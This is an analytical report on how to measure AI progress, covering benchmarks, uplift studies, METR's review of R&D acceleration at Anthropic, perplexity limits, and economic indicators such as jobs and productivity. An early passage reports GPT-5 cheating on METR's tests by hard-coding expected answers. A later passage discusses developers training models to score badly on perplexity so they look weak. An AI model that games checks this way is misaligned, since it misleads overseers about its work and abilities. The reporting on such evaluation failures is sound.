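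Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target, and the time horizon has become a target. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is ending. *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025. A developer could raise a score that depends on so few tasks by training on similar ones, without making the system much better at anything else.

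AI systems can also exploit a test without the developer planning it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during METR's evaluation, which found many cases of cheating. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a system can pass a check without doing the work, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer only for the test cases. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers correct the scores. Without these corrections, the horizons would be too long, probably by more for the systems that are best at finding loopholes.

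### Weak connection to real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A computer can score every task used to make the graph, no task involves working with anyone else, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. It also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

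Witkin's conclusion is too strong, since a system that could not do self-contained tasks would be unlikely to do well on messier ones. But performance at work can improve at a different rate from performance on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

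The company data are also biased, because staff choose which work to hand over. If they give a better system harder or vaguer tasks, its success rate will rise less than its ability. The gap Naam found is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The company data are more relevant to a ministry interested in jobs, while the benchmark may be more useful to one worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can retry until something works.

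### How much AI speeds up the work

RAND identifies research automation as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It is usually measured by uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a given kind of work.

The most rigorous measurement, and one of the oldest, is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

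The slowdown itself is out of date, because the tools have improved enormously since then. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters, because most later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. For example, the LessWrong user wunan discusses figures in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported their own uplift, and METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI changed the value of their work. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also published how much code its typical engineer adds to the company's software each day.

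| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Early 2025 | Speed on real tasks | 0.84× |
| Anthropic's heaviest users, as reported by wunan | Late 2025 | Self-reported productivity | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
| METR's survey | March 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 2× (1.3× a year earlier) |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Early 2026 | Speed of research engineering | 1.6× |
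| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8× |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. The difference between the median and the mean among its heavy users suggests a few people gave very high answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, possibly because they knew about the trial.

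METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

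### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Suppose coding takes up a share f of a researcher's time, and AI makes it s times as fast. If nothing else changes, the researcher's total speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even if coding became instantaneous, the speed-up could not exceed 2, because researchers would still have to choose problems, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean.

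This formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when code becomes easier to produce, they write more of it, including code that was not worth writing before. In an online discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter calculates that if coding used to take half of working time, and each unit of progress needed fixed amounts of code and other work, code output could at most have doubled. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either the amounts must not be fixed or much of the extra code must add little. Another commenter describes a team that now tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

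Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. If a company's chips are already busy, a researcher who can prepare ten experiments in a day instead of two may still be able to run only three. The gain then depends on the researcher's judgement in picking the best three.

METR has tried to measure research output more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Cutting it by a further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

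Six AI systems each spent up to $10,000 trying to improve on a recent record. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. This suggests that AI was already good value for small improvements but not for large ones. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and improvements were hard to find because people had already optimised the record heavily. The method is promising because it counts the cost of failed ideas, which took up most of the human contestants' time.

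### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also measured the acceleration inside Anthropic, using staff interviews and internal data, including results from unreleased models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

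The main evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

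Faster progress without a matching rise in compute or staff was one of the signs that would favour research automation over normal technology. METR's report is the best evidence so far that this has happened, but its main measurement shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks behind it. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. METR notes both problems and adds that its figure could be too low for predicting future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

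Scores can also rise faster for reasons other than research automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The evidence for research automation therefore comes more from METR's analysis of the causes than from the acceleration.

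Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not speed up the whole company equally. If the staff were right, most of their gain did not translate into progress on the models, perhaps because they had to wait for compute or review each other's work. They probably overestimated the gain, as the developers in METR's trial did.

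### What would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked what milestones would mark a rapid acceleration, and they often also asked what evidence would change the interviewee's mind. The most common answers concerned coding ability (mentioned eight times) and demonstrations of AI doing research on its own (five times). The table compares some of the interviewees' suggestions with the evidence available in late 2026.

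| Suggested sign | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI completes 40-hour tasks | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Anthropic's staff reported 12×, but METR gave this little weight |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | No published test of this kind among METR's measures |
| AI proposes a new way to train models after their initial training, and shows that it works at a realistic scale | METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own |
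| Companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use | Anthropic had three unreleased models stronger than its public ones |

Some suggestions would separate the scenarios better than others. A system could complete long coding tasks, a natural step towards research automation, and still be poor at choosing what to study. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One researcher at a large technology company therefore proposed testing whether AI can judge research ideas in a field it was not trained on. The result would be much more informative than another gain in coding, provided the test used ideas whose outcomes were not yet public.

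A nonprofit researcher preferred demonstrations to benchmarks. If an AI system trained a useful model with almost no human help, even if it couldn't do so reliably, anyone could understand what had happened. But the success might be one lucky run after many failures, so an observer would also want to know how many attempts it took.

Most interviewed researchers at AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more internal evidence, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Field and colleagues recruited partly through personal recommendations, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews are therefore more useful for finding possible indicators than for measuring what researchers in general believe.

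### Evidence that stays inside companies

The most informative evidence would be the results of unreleased models, records of how AI contributes to experiments, and the pace of progress with and without its help, but companies hold almost all of it. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, followed by the shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers are not available for research. Others thought companies would have to release such models to earn revenue and satisfy investors.

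METR's work at Anthropic shows that access to unreleased models can change estimates of AI acceleration. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and including newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. An outside observer with every public score could therefore have missed the acceleration.

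Even company reports arrive late. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. METR's report four months after that cut-off covered two more models. If the speed of progress is doubling, a delay of a few months leaves more progress unreported each year.

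Much of the evidence METR had access to is still not public. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says that the bulk of the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions was removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but withholding the details leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR also reported no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

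Sarma and colleagues think that companies can best monitor research automation, but that none may want to be the first to report figures that could help competitors or attract regulation. They suggest that companies agree on standard measures, either voluntarily or with a government's help. A second team of evaluators with the same access as METR would also help, since it could check METR's conclusions without publishing the details.

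### Perplexity as a limit on progress

In late 2026, the choice of measure became part of a debate about slowing AI down. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

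A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. If it gave the N words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words in a text. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

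Perplexity is an attractive measure of AI capability because it takes little computation, needs no human graders, and changes smoothly as developers train models with more compute and data. It is also less prone to saturation than a set of questions, because no model predicts text perfectly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results instead of training it to predict text. This can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity, so a company near the limit could keep making its models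 more capable.

Goodhart's law would also apply here, because a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weak, whereas they normally want high benchmark scores. A developer could train a model to predict the chosen text badly while leaving its other abilities intact. Keeping the test texts secret would not prevent this if the training made the model worse at predicting text in general. Comparisons between companies would also need common rules for calculating perplexity, which depends on the length of the pieces into which each model divides text.

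A very low perplexity on unseen text is still strong evidence that a model has learned a great deal, but a high perplexity is much weaker evidence that it has not. A limit based on perplexity alone would probably restrain a company that improved its models through better text prediction, but not one that reached the same ability through reinforcement learning.

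## Economic signs: investment, adoption, jobs and productivity

Economic statistics avoid some of the weaknesses of capability tests. AI companies can't inflate national employment figures by training for them, as they can with test scores, and a firm that keeps paying for an AI system has probably found a use for it. But most economic series respond slowly to AI, and recessions, interest rates and an ageing population also affect them. The table gives rough expectations for seven series, in about the order AI should affect them.

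| Series | Slow progress | Steady progress | Accelerating progress | When the paths should separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Falls once returns disappoint | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, up to the limits of power and chips | Quickly if it falls, otherwise hardly at all |
| AI revenue | Levels off | Grows enough to pay for the equipment | Outgrows most forecasts | One to two years |
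| Long-term real interest rates | Little change | Little change | Rise | As soon as investors expect it |
| Depth of adoption | Many users, few reorganised firms | Gradual reorganisation | Similar at first, then firms hand over whole jobs | Two to five years |
| Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations | Gap stops widening | Gap widens slowly | Gap spreads to experienced workers | One to three years |
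| Productivity growth | No lasting change | Up by a few tenths of a point | Up by about a point or more | Five years or more |
| Labour's share of income | Drifts | Falls slowly | Falls quickly | Five years or more |

### Investment and revenue

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. An increase of up to 80% in one year is unusually large, but record spending does little to show whether AI progress is steady or accelerating.

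How companies pay for construction is more informative. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. In November, according to Reuters, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 and that AI financing was increasingly circular. For example, a chip maker that invests in an AI company may be funding its own sales. Spending that depends on borrowing can stop if lenders lose confidence, regardless of how the technology is progressing.

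*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from an International Monetary Fund exercise in which investors turn sceptical in 2027 because early returns disappoint. Companies that borrowed to build data centres come under financial strain, but AI still reaches the level of human experts within five years. A crash in investment would therefore be good evidence that customers were paying less than investors had hoped, but weaker evidence that AI had stopped improving.

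Revenue is a better check on whether the spending makes sense. Suppose $740 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return. The equipment has to earn about $195 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff, and each further year of similar spending adds about the same amount. The true figure is lower, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the spending is for ordinary cloud services. If AI revenue stayed far below the required level for two years, slow progress or slow adoption would become more likely.

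High revenue is less useful for distinguishing steady progress from acceleration, because a company that expected its models to automate research might reserve the best ones and the chips to run them for its own use, and so earn less than it could. *AI 2027* predicted revenue and valuations for specific dates, and these predictions are easier to grade than most of its claims.

### What interest rates imply

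Share prices move early but are hard to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits. It also tends to raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better guide to what investors expect. Their argument rests on a standard formula:

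real interest rate = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is their yearly chance of dying. People who expect to be much richer, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Either belief should raise interest rates, so if rates stay low, investors presumably expect neither outcome soon.

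The effect depends heavily on how confident investors are. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, δ = 0 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. The table shows the rate on a 30-year bond if investors think AI might raise growth to 10% after ten years.

| Probability that investors give to 10% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A bond's price reflects an average over possible futures, and a fixed payment is worth little in a future where everyone is rich. The possibility of explosive growth therefore has little effect on the price until investors think it quite likely. Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not certain of explosive growth, but investors could still see a 10% chance of it. Barhoumi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that real interest rates gave limited evidence that markets were pricing in extremely rapid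 growth in the near term.

Government deficits, central banks and the savings of ageing populations also move real rates, often by more than the 0.3 points in the second row. The AI boom also pushes them up, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with other borrowers. Rates could therefore rise during a bubble that later bursts.

People who expect faster growth might also not save less. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers would not expect to be richer. Workers afraid of losing their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down despite the expected growth. Investors may also be wrong. Few make bets that take 20 years to pay off, so the minority who expect rapid progress may not have enough money to move the market.

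Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer the last objection by saying that anyone who disagrees with the market can profit by betting that rates will rise. That is a fair challenge to people who expect AGI soon, but it doesn't make the market's forecast correct. A sustained rise in long-term real rates without larger deficits or tighter monetary policy would be evidence for an acceleration scenario. The absence of a rise is only weak evidence against one. A rise would also matter to governments with large debts because, as Barhoumi and colleagues point out, their interest costs could go up before any extra growth arrived.

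### Adoption

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys finding that nearly half of US workers use AI. That share is a poor measure of economic effects. If half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the saving is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1.25% of working time. The saving could be ten times as large with the same share of users. The share can also saturate, as benchmarks do, because it cannot pass 100% however much more people come to rely on AI.

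Better measures would track hours of use, spending per worker, and whether people give AI whole tasks or ask it for help. The Anthropic Economic Index attempts to measure the last of these by sorting conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, into those that automate a task and those that assist a person with it. It covers only Anthropic's customers, who may not be typical.

Low prices do not guarantee that firms will adopt AI. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain leading models fell by over 99%, but regulatory uncertainty, compliance costs, distrust and organisational inertia still held firms back. AI capability could therefore accelerate for several years while adoption grew much as it would under steady progress. The difference between accelerating and steady progress would probably appear first in firms that redesign a process so that nobody does the old job.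 Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI would miss this change.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Firms that need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so AI should affect people entering the workforce first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University look for this effect in monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, a rating of how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and divide the ranking into fifths.

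Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring and is largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

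The gap measured in the study grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, without adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm. The study's headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% that November and 19% in August 2026, but the last figure is not comparable with the first two because only those two include the adjustment.

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for possible causes other than exposure in a second analysis. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed.

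| Adjustment | Gap at firms followed since 2018 | Gap at firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −17.4% |
| Working from home | −15.2% | −18.5% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1% | −5.9% |
| All three | −8.0% | −5.1% |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap in these data. Education explains half of it or more, and what remains in the last row could be due to chance. The dispute is mainly about how to interpret this. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, or demand for graduates fell for a reason other than AI, the adjusted figures are closer to the truth. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees provide. If that is why firms hire fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. We can't tell from these data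 which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when knowledge workers could work from home, and began to lose ground in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 percentage points since that peak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count 13 of those points as a return to the level of 2018 and 2019, and the other 17 as a new decline. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, so the decline since then needs another explanation, though it may not be AI.

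### Studies that find little effect

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2% in the American Community Survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2% in the ADP records. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21% and 23%. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did much better in the survey. ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The Stanford figure is probably about right for large white-collar employers and too high for the whole country.

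A report by the Budget Lab at Yale, which Brookings summarised in 2025, measured how much the mix of occupations across the labour market had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It found overall stability and no sign of AI automating jobs at scale. This is consistent with the Stanford study, because the shortfall that study found would be hard to see in a measure of the whole labour market. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 19% shortfall in that group is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1%, of total employment, spread over three and a half years.

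A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard challenges the AI explanation more directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a similar decline in early-career jobs, but the decline was no stronger at firms that had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, we would expect the sharpest decline at those firms. AI could still be the cause if growing firms adopt it sooner, or if firms without it also delay hiring because they expect to need fewer people. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the sharpest declines in states where people use Claude most, but those states differ in other ways too. The Danish result should still lower confidence that AI explains most of the gap.

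The most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), uses the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate to study the graduates of 2026. It compares June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among the new graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but are not actively searching makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

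Both results can be true. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and becomes a care assistant adds to the Stanford gap but not to unemployment. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Fairlie and Wu's result should therefore reassure an official who wants early warning of mass unemployment more than an official who wants to know whether a computing degree still leads to a computing job.

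Recent graduates had higher unemployment than workers in general in June 2026, at 5.7% compared with 4.1%, according to WPSU's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Economists also have explanations besides AI. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* describes research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but hire few new people. The researchers attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to demand for AI skills. Economists at the New York Fed found that young workers' unemployment had risen by a percentage point in jobs that people can do remotely, possibly because firms find it hard to train beginners at a distance.

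AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but nobody has established by how much. This reduction is so far only weak evidence of whether AI progress is steady or accelerating. It would be stronger evidence if it spread to people over 30, or if dismissals began to rise. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks dismissals through unemployment insurance claims, and Stanford now updates its own measures every month. Official statistics on occupations are far slower. *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* (Boesler, May 2026) reported that 17 of 18 occupations on a government list of exposed jobs had together lost 1.6% of their workers, but the figures covered the year to May 2025.

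### Growth and productivity under rapid progress

In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, run from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked how rapid progress in AI would affect national statistics. The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineering. On average, the 69 economists in the sample gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The table shows their median forecasts, first with no scenario assumed and then assuming rapid progress.

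| | 2025 | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The growth rates are five-year averages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Karger and colleagues estimate that, in the rapid scenario, AI accounts for roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050, or about 10 million jobs. Most of the rest comes from an ageing population.

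These forecasts change little even when they assume rapid AI progress. Economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, while AI experts expected 5.3%, which is still far from explosive growth.

The economists' uncertainty makes GDP a poor sign of which scenario is unfolding. Together, they give an 80% chance that average growth to 2030 will be between 0.7% and 4.6%, or between 1.2% and 6.4% if progress is rapid. If both forecasts follow bell curves, average growth of 4% over five years is only about 1.1 times as likely under rapid progress as under the overall forecast. The overall forecast already includes the chance of rapid progress, so this ratio multiplies the probability of rapid progress, not its odds. Growth of 4% would therefore raise that probability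 from 14% to about 15%. Growth of 6% would be about 5.1 times as likely under rapid progress, and would raise the probability to about 71% (0.14 × 5.1).

Productivity data would also be slow to show the effect of rapid AI progress. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. On the economists' figures, rapid progress would add 0.8 percentage points to growth. If growth varies from year to year by about 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and shifts between industries, an average over n years has a typical error of 1.5/√n points. It would then take about 14 years for the 0.8-point difference to reach twice that error. A government cannot wait that long, and one good or bad year of productivity growth should hardly change its view.

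Respondents disagreed mostly because they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. If so, better capability scores will not resolve their disagreement, and evidence on adoption and productivity will matter more. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited appear in the results, which is a weakness. They also answered before AI's advances in mathematics and cyber operations later in 2026, so their 14% estimate may be out of date. This is less of a problem for the rapid-scenario forecasts, which already assume highly capable AI.

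### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures can also be misleading. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why. A firm that adopts a technology such as electricity or AI has to redesign its processes, retrain staff and reorganise data before it gains much. This work is an investment in later output, but national accounts record most of it as an ordinary cost. Early on, people spend time on work that produces no recorded output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the firm benefits from an asset that never appeared in the accounts, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

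Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a year. In the first year of adoption, four of them stop producing to redesign the work. In the second year, six do this, and the other 94 make 1.04 units each. By the third year, the redesign is finished, and all 100 make 1.1 units each.

| Year | Recorded output | Recorded growth | Output including the redesign | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
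| 1 | 96 | −4% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 97.8 | 2% | 104 | 4% |
| 3 | 110 | 13% | 110 | 6% |

The last two columns value the redesign at what the workers would otherwise have produced. Someone who saw only the official figures would infer two years of failure and then a sudden boom, but neither happened.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted US data for the hidden investment that went with computers and software, and found that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. They inferred the size of this investment from the stock market, where companies with many computers were worth far more than the computers had cost. That method would be risky for AI in 2026, because high share prices could reflect a bubble rather than hidden assets.

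Because of the J-curve, weak productivity statistics are consistent with a fast scenario, at least for the first few years, but they would also be weak if AI were not very useful. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain them should therefore say how long the dip will last and look for the investment behind it, such as staff hours spent on retraining and redesign. If firms are not reorganising, they are not building the hidden asset that the J-curve assumes, and the simplest explanation of weak productivity is that AI has not yet had much effect.

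### Labour's share and Nordhaus's tests

If AI does work that people used to do, more of the economy's income should go to the owners of AI and other capital. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This fits a scenario of growing automation, but profits also rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition. The measure also has a technical flaw, because gross income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If this replacement cost added 1% to gross income and nothing else changed, labour's share would fall from 50% to 49.5%, even though no worker or shareholder would be better or worse off.

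William Nordhaus, an economist best known for his work on climate change, combined labour's share with several other measures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). By a singularity he meant a point beyond which growth keeps accelerating because computers and AI take over more and more of production. He derived his tests from the theory of economic growth. In a simplified version, output Y depends on labour L and capital K, and technology multiplies the effectiveness of capital by A:

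Y = [a(AK)^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant a sets the starting importance of capital. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If σ is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck that limits how much cheap computing can raise output. If σ is above 1, capital can increasingly replace labour, and output eventually becomes proportional to AK. A society that reinvests a fixed share of its output then adds capital at a rate proportional to A, so if A keeps rising, growth speeds up without limit.

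Income shares reveal which case applies, because the formula implies that:

capital's share / labour's share = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/L)^r

When σ is above 1, capital's share must rise as effective capital per worker grows. Nordhaus worked out seven such signs and checked them against US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? | What a new test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods | No | A value for free or very cheap AI services |
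| Productivity growth accelerates | No | A correction for the J-curve |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | A share measured after depreciation |
| Capital grows faster than output, and increasingly so | No | Up-to-date figures for data centres |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | No | Chip prices adjusted for quality |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | A way to count trained models as capital |
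| Wage growth accelerates | No | Wages for exposed and unexposed jobs |

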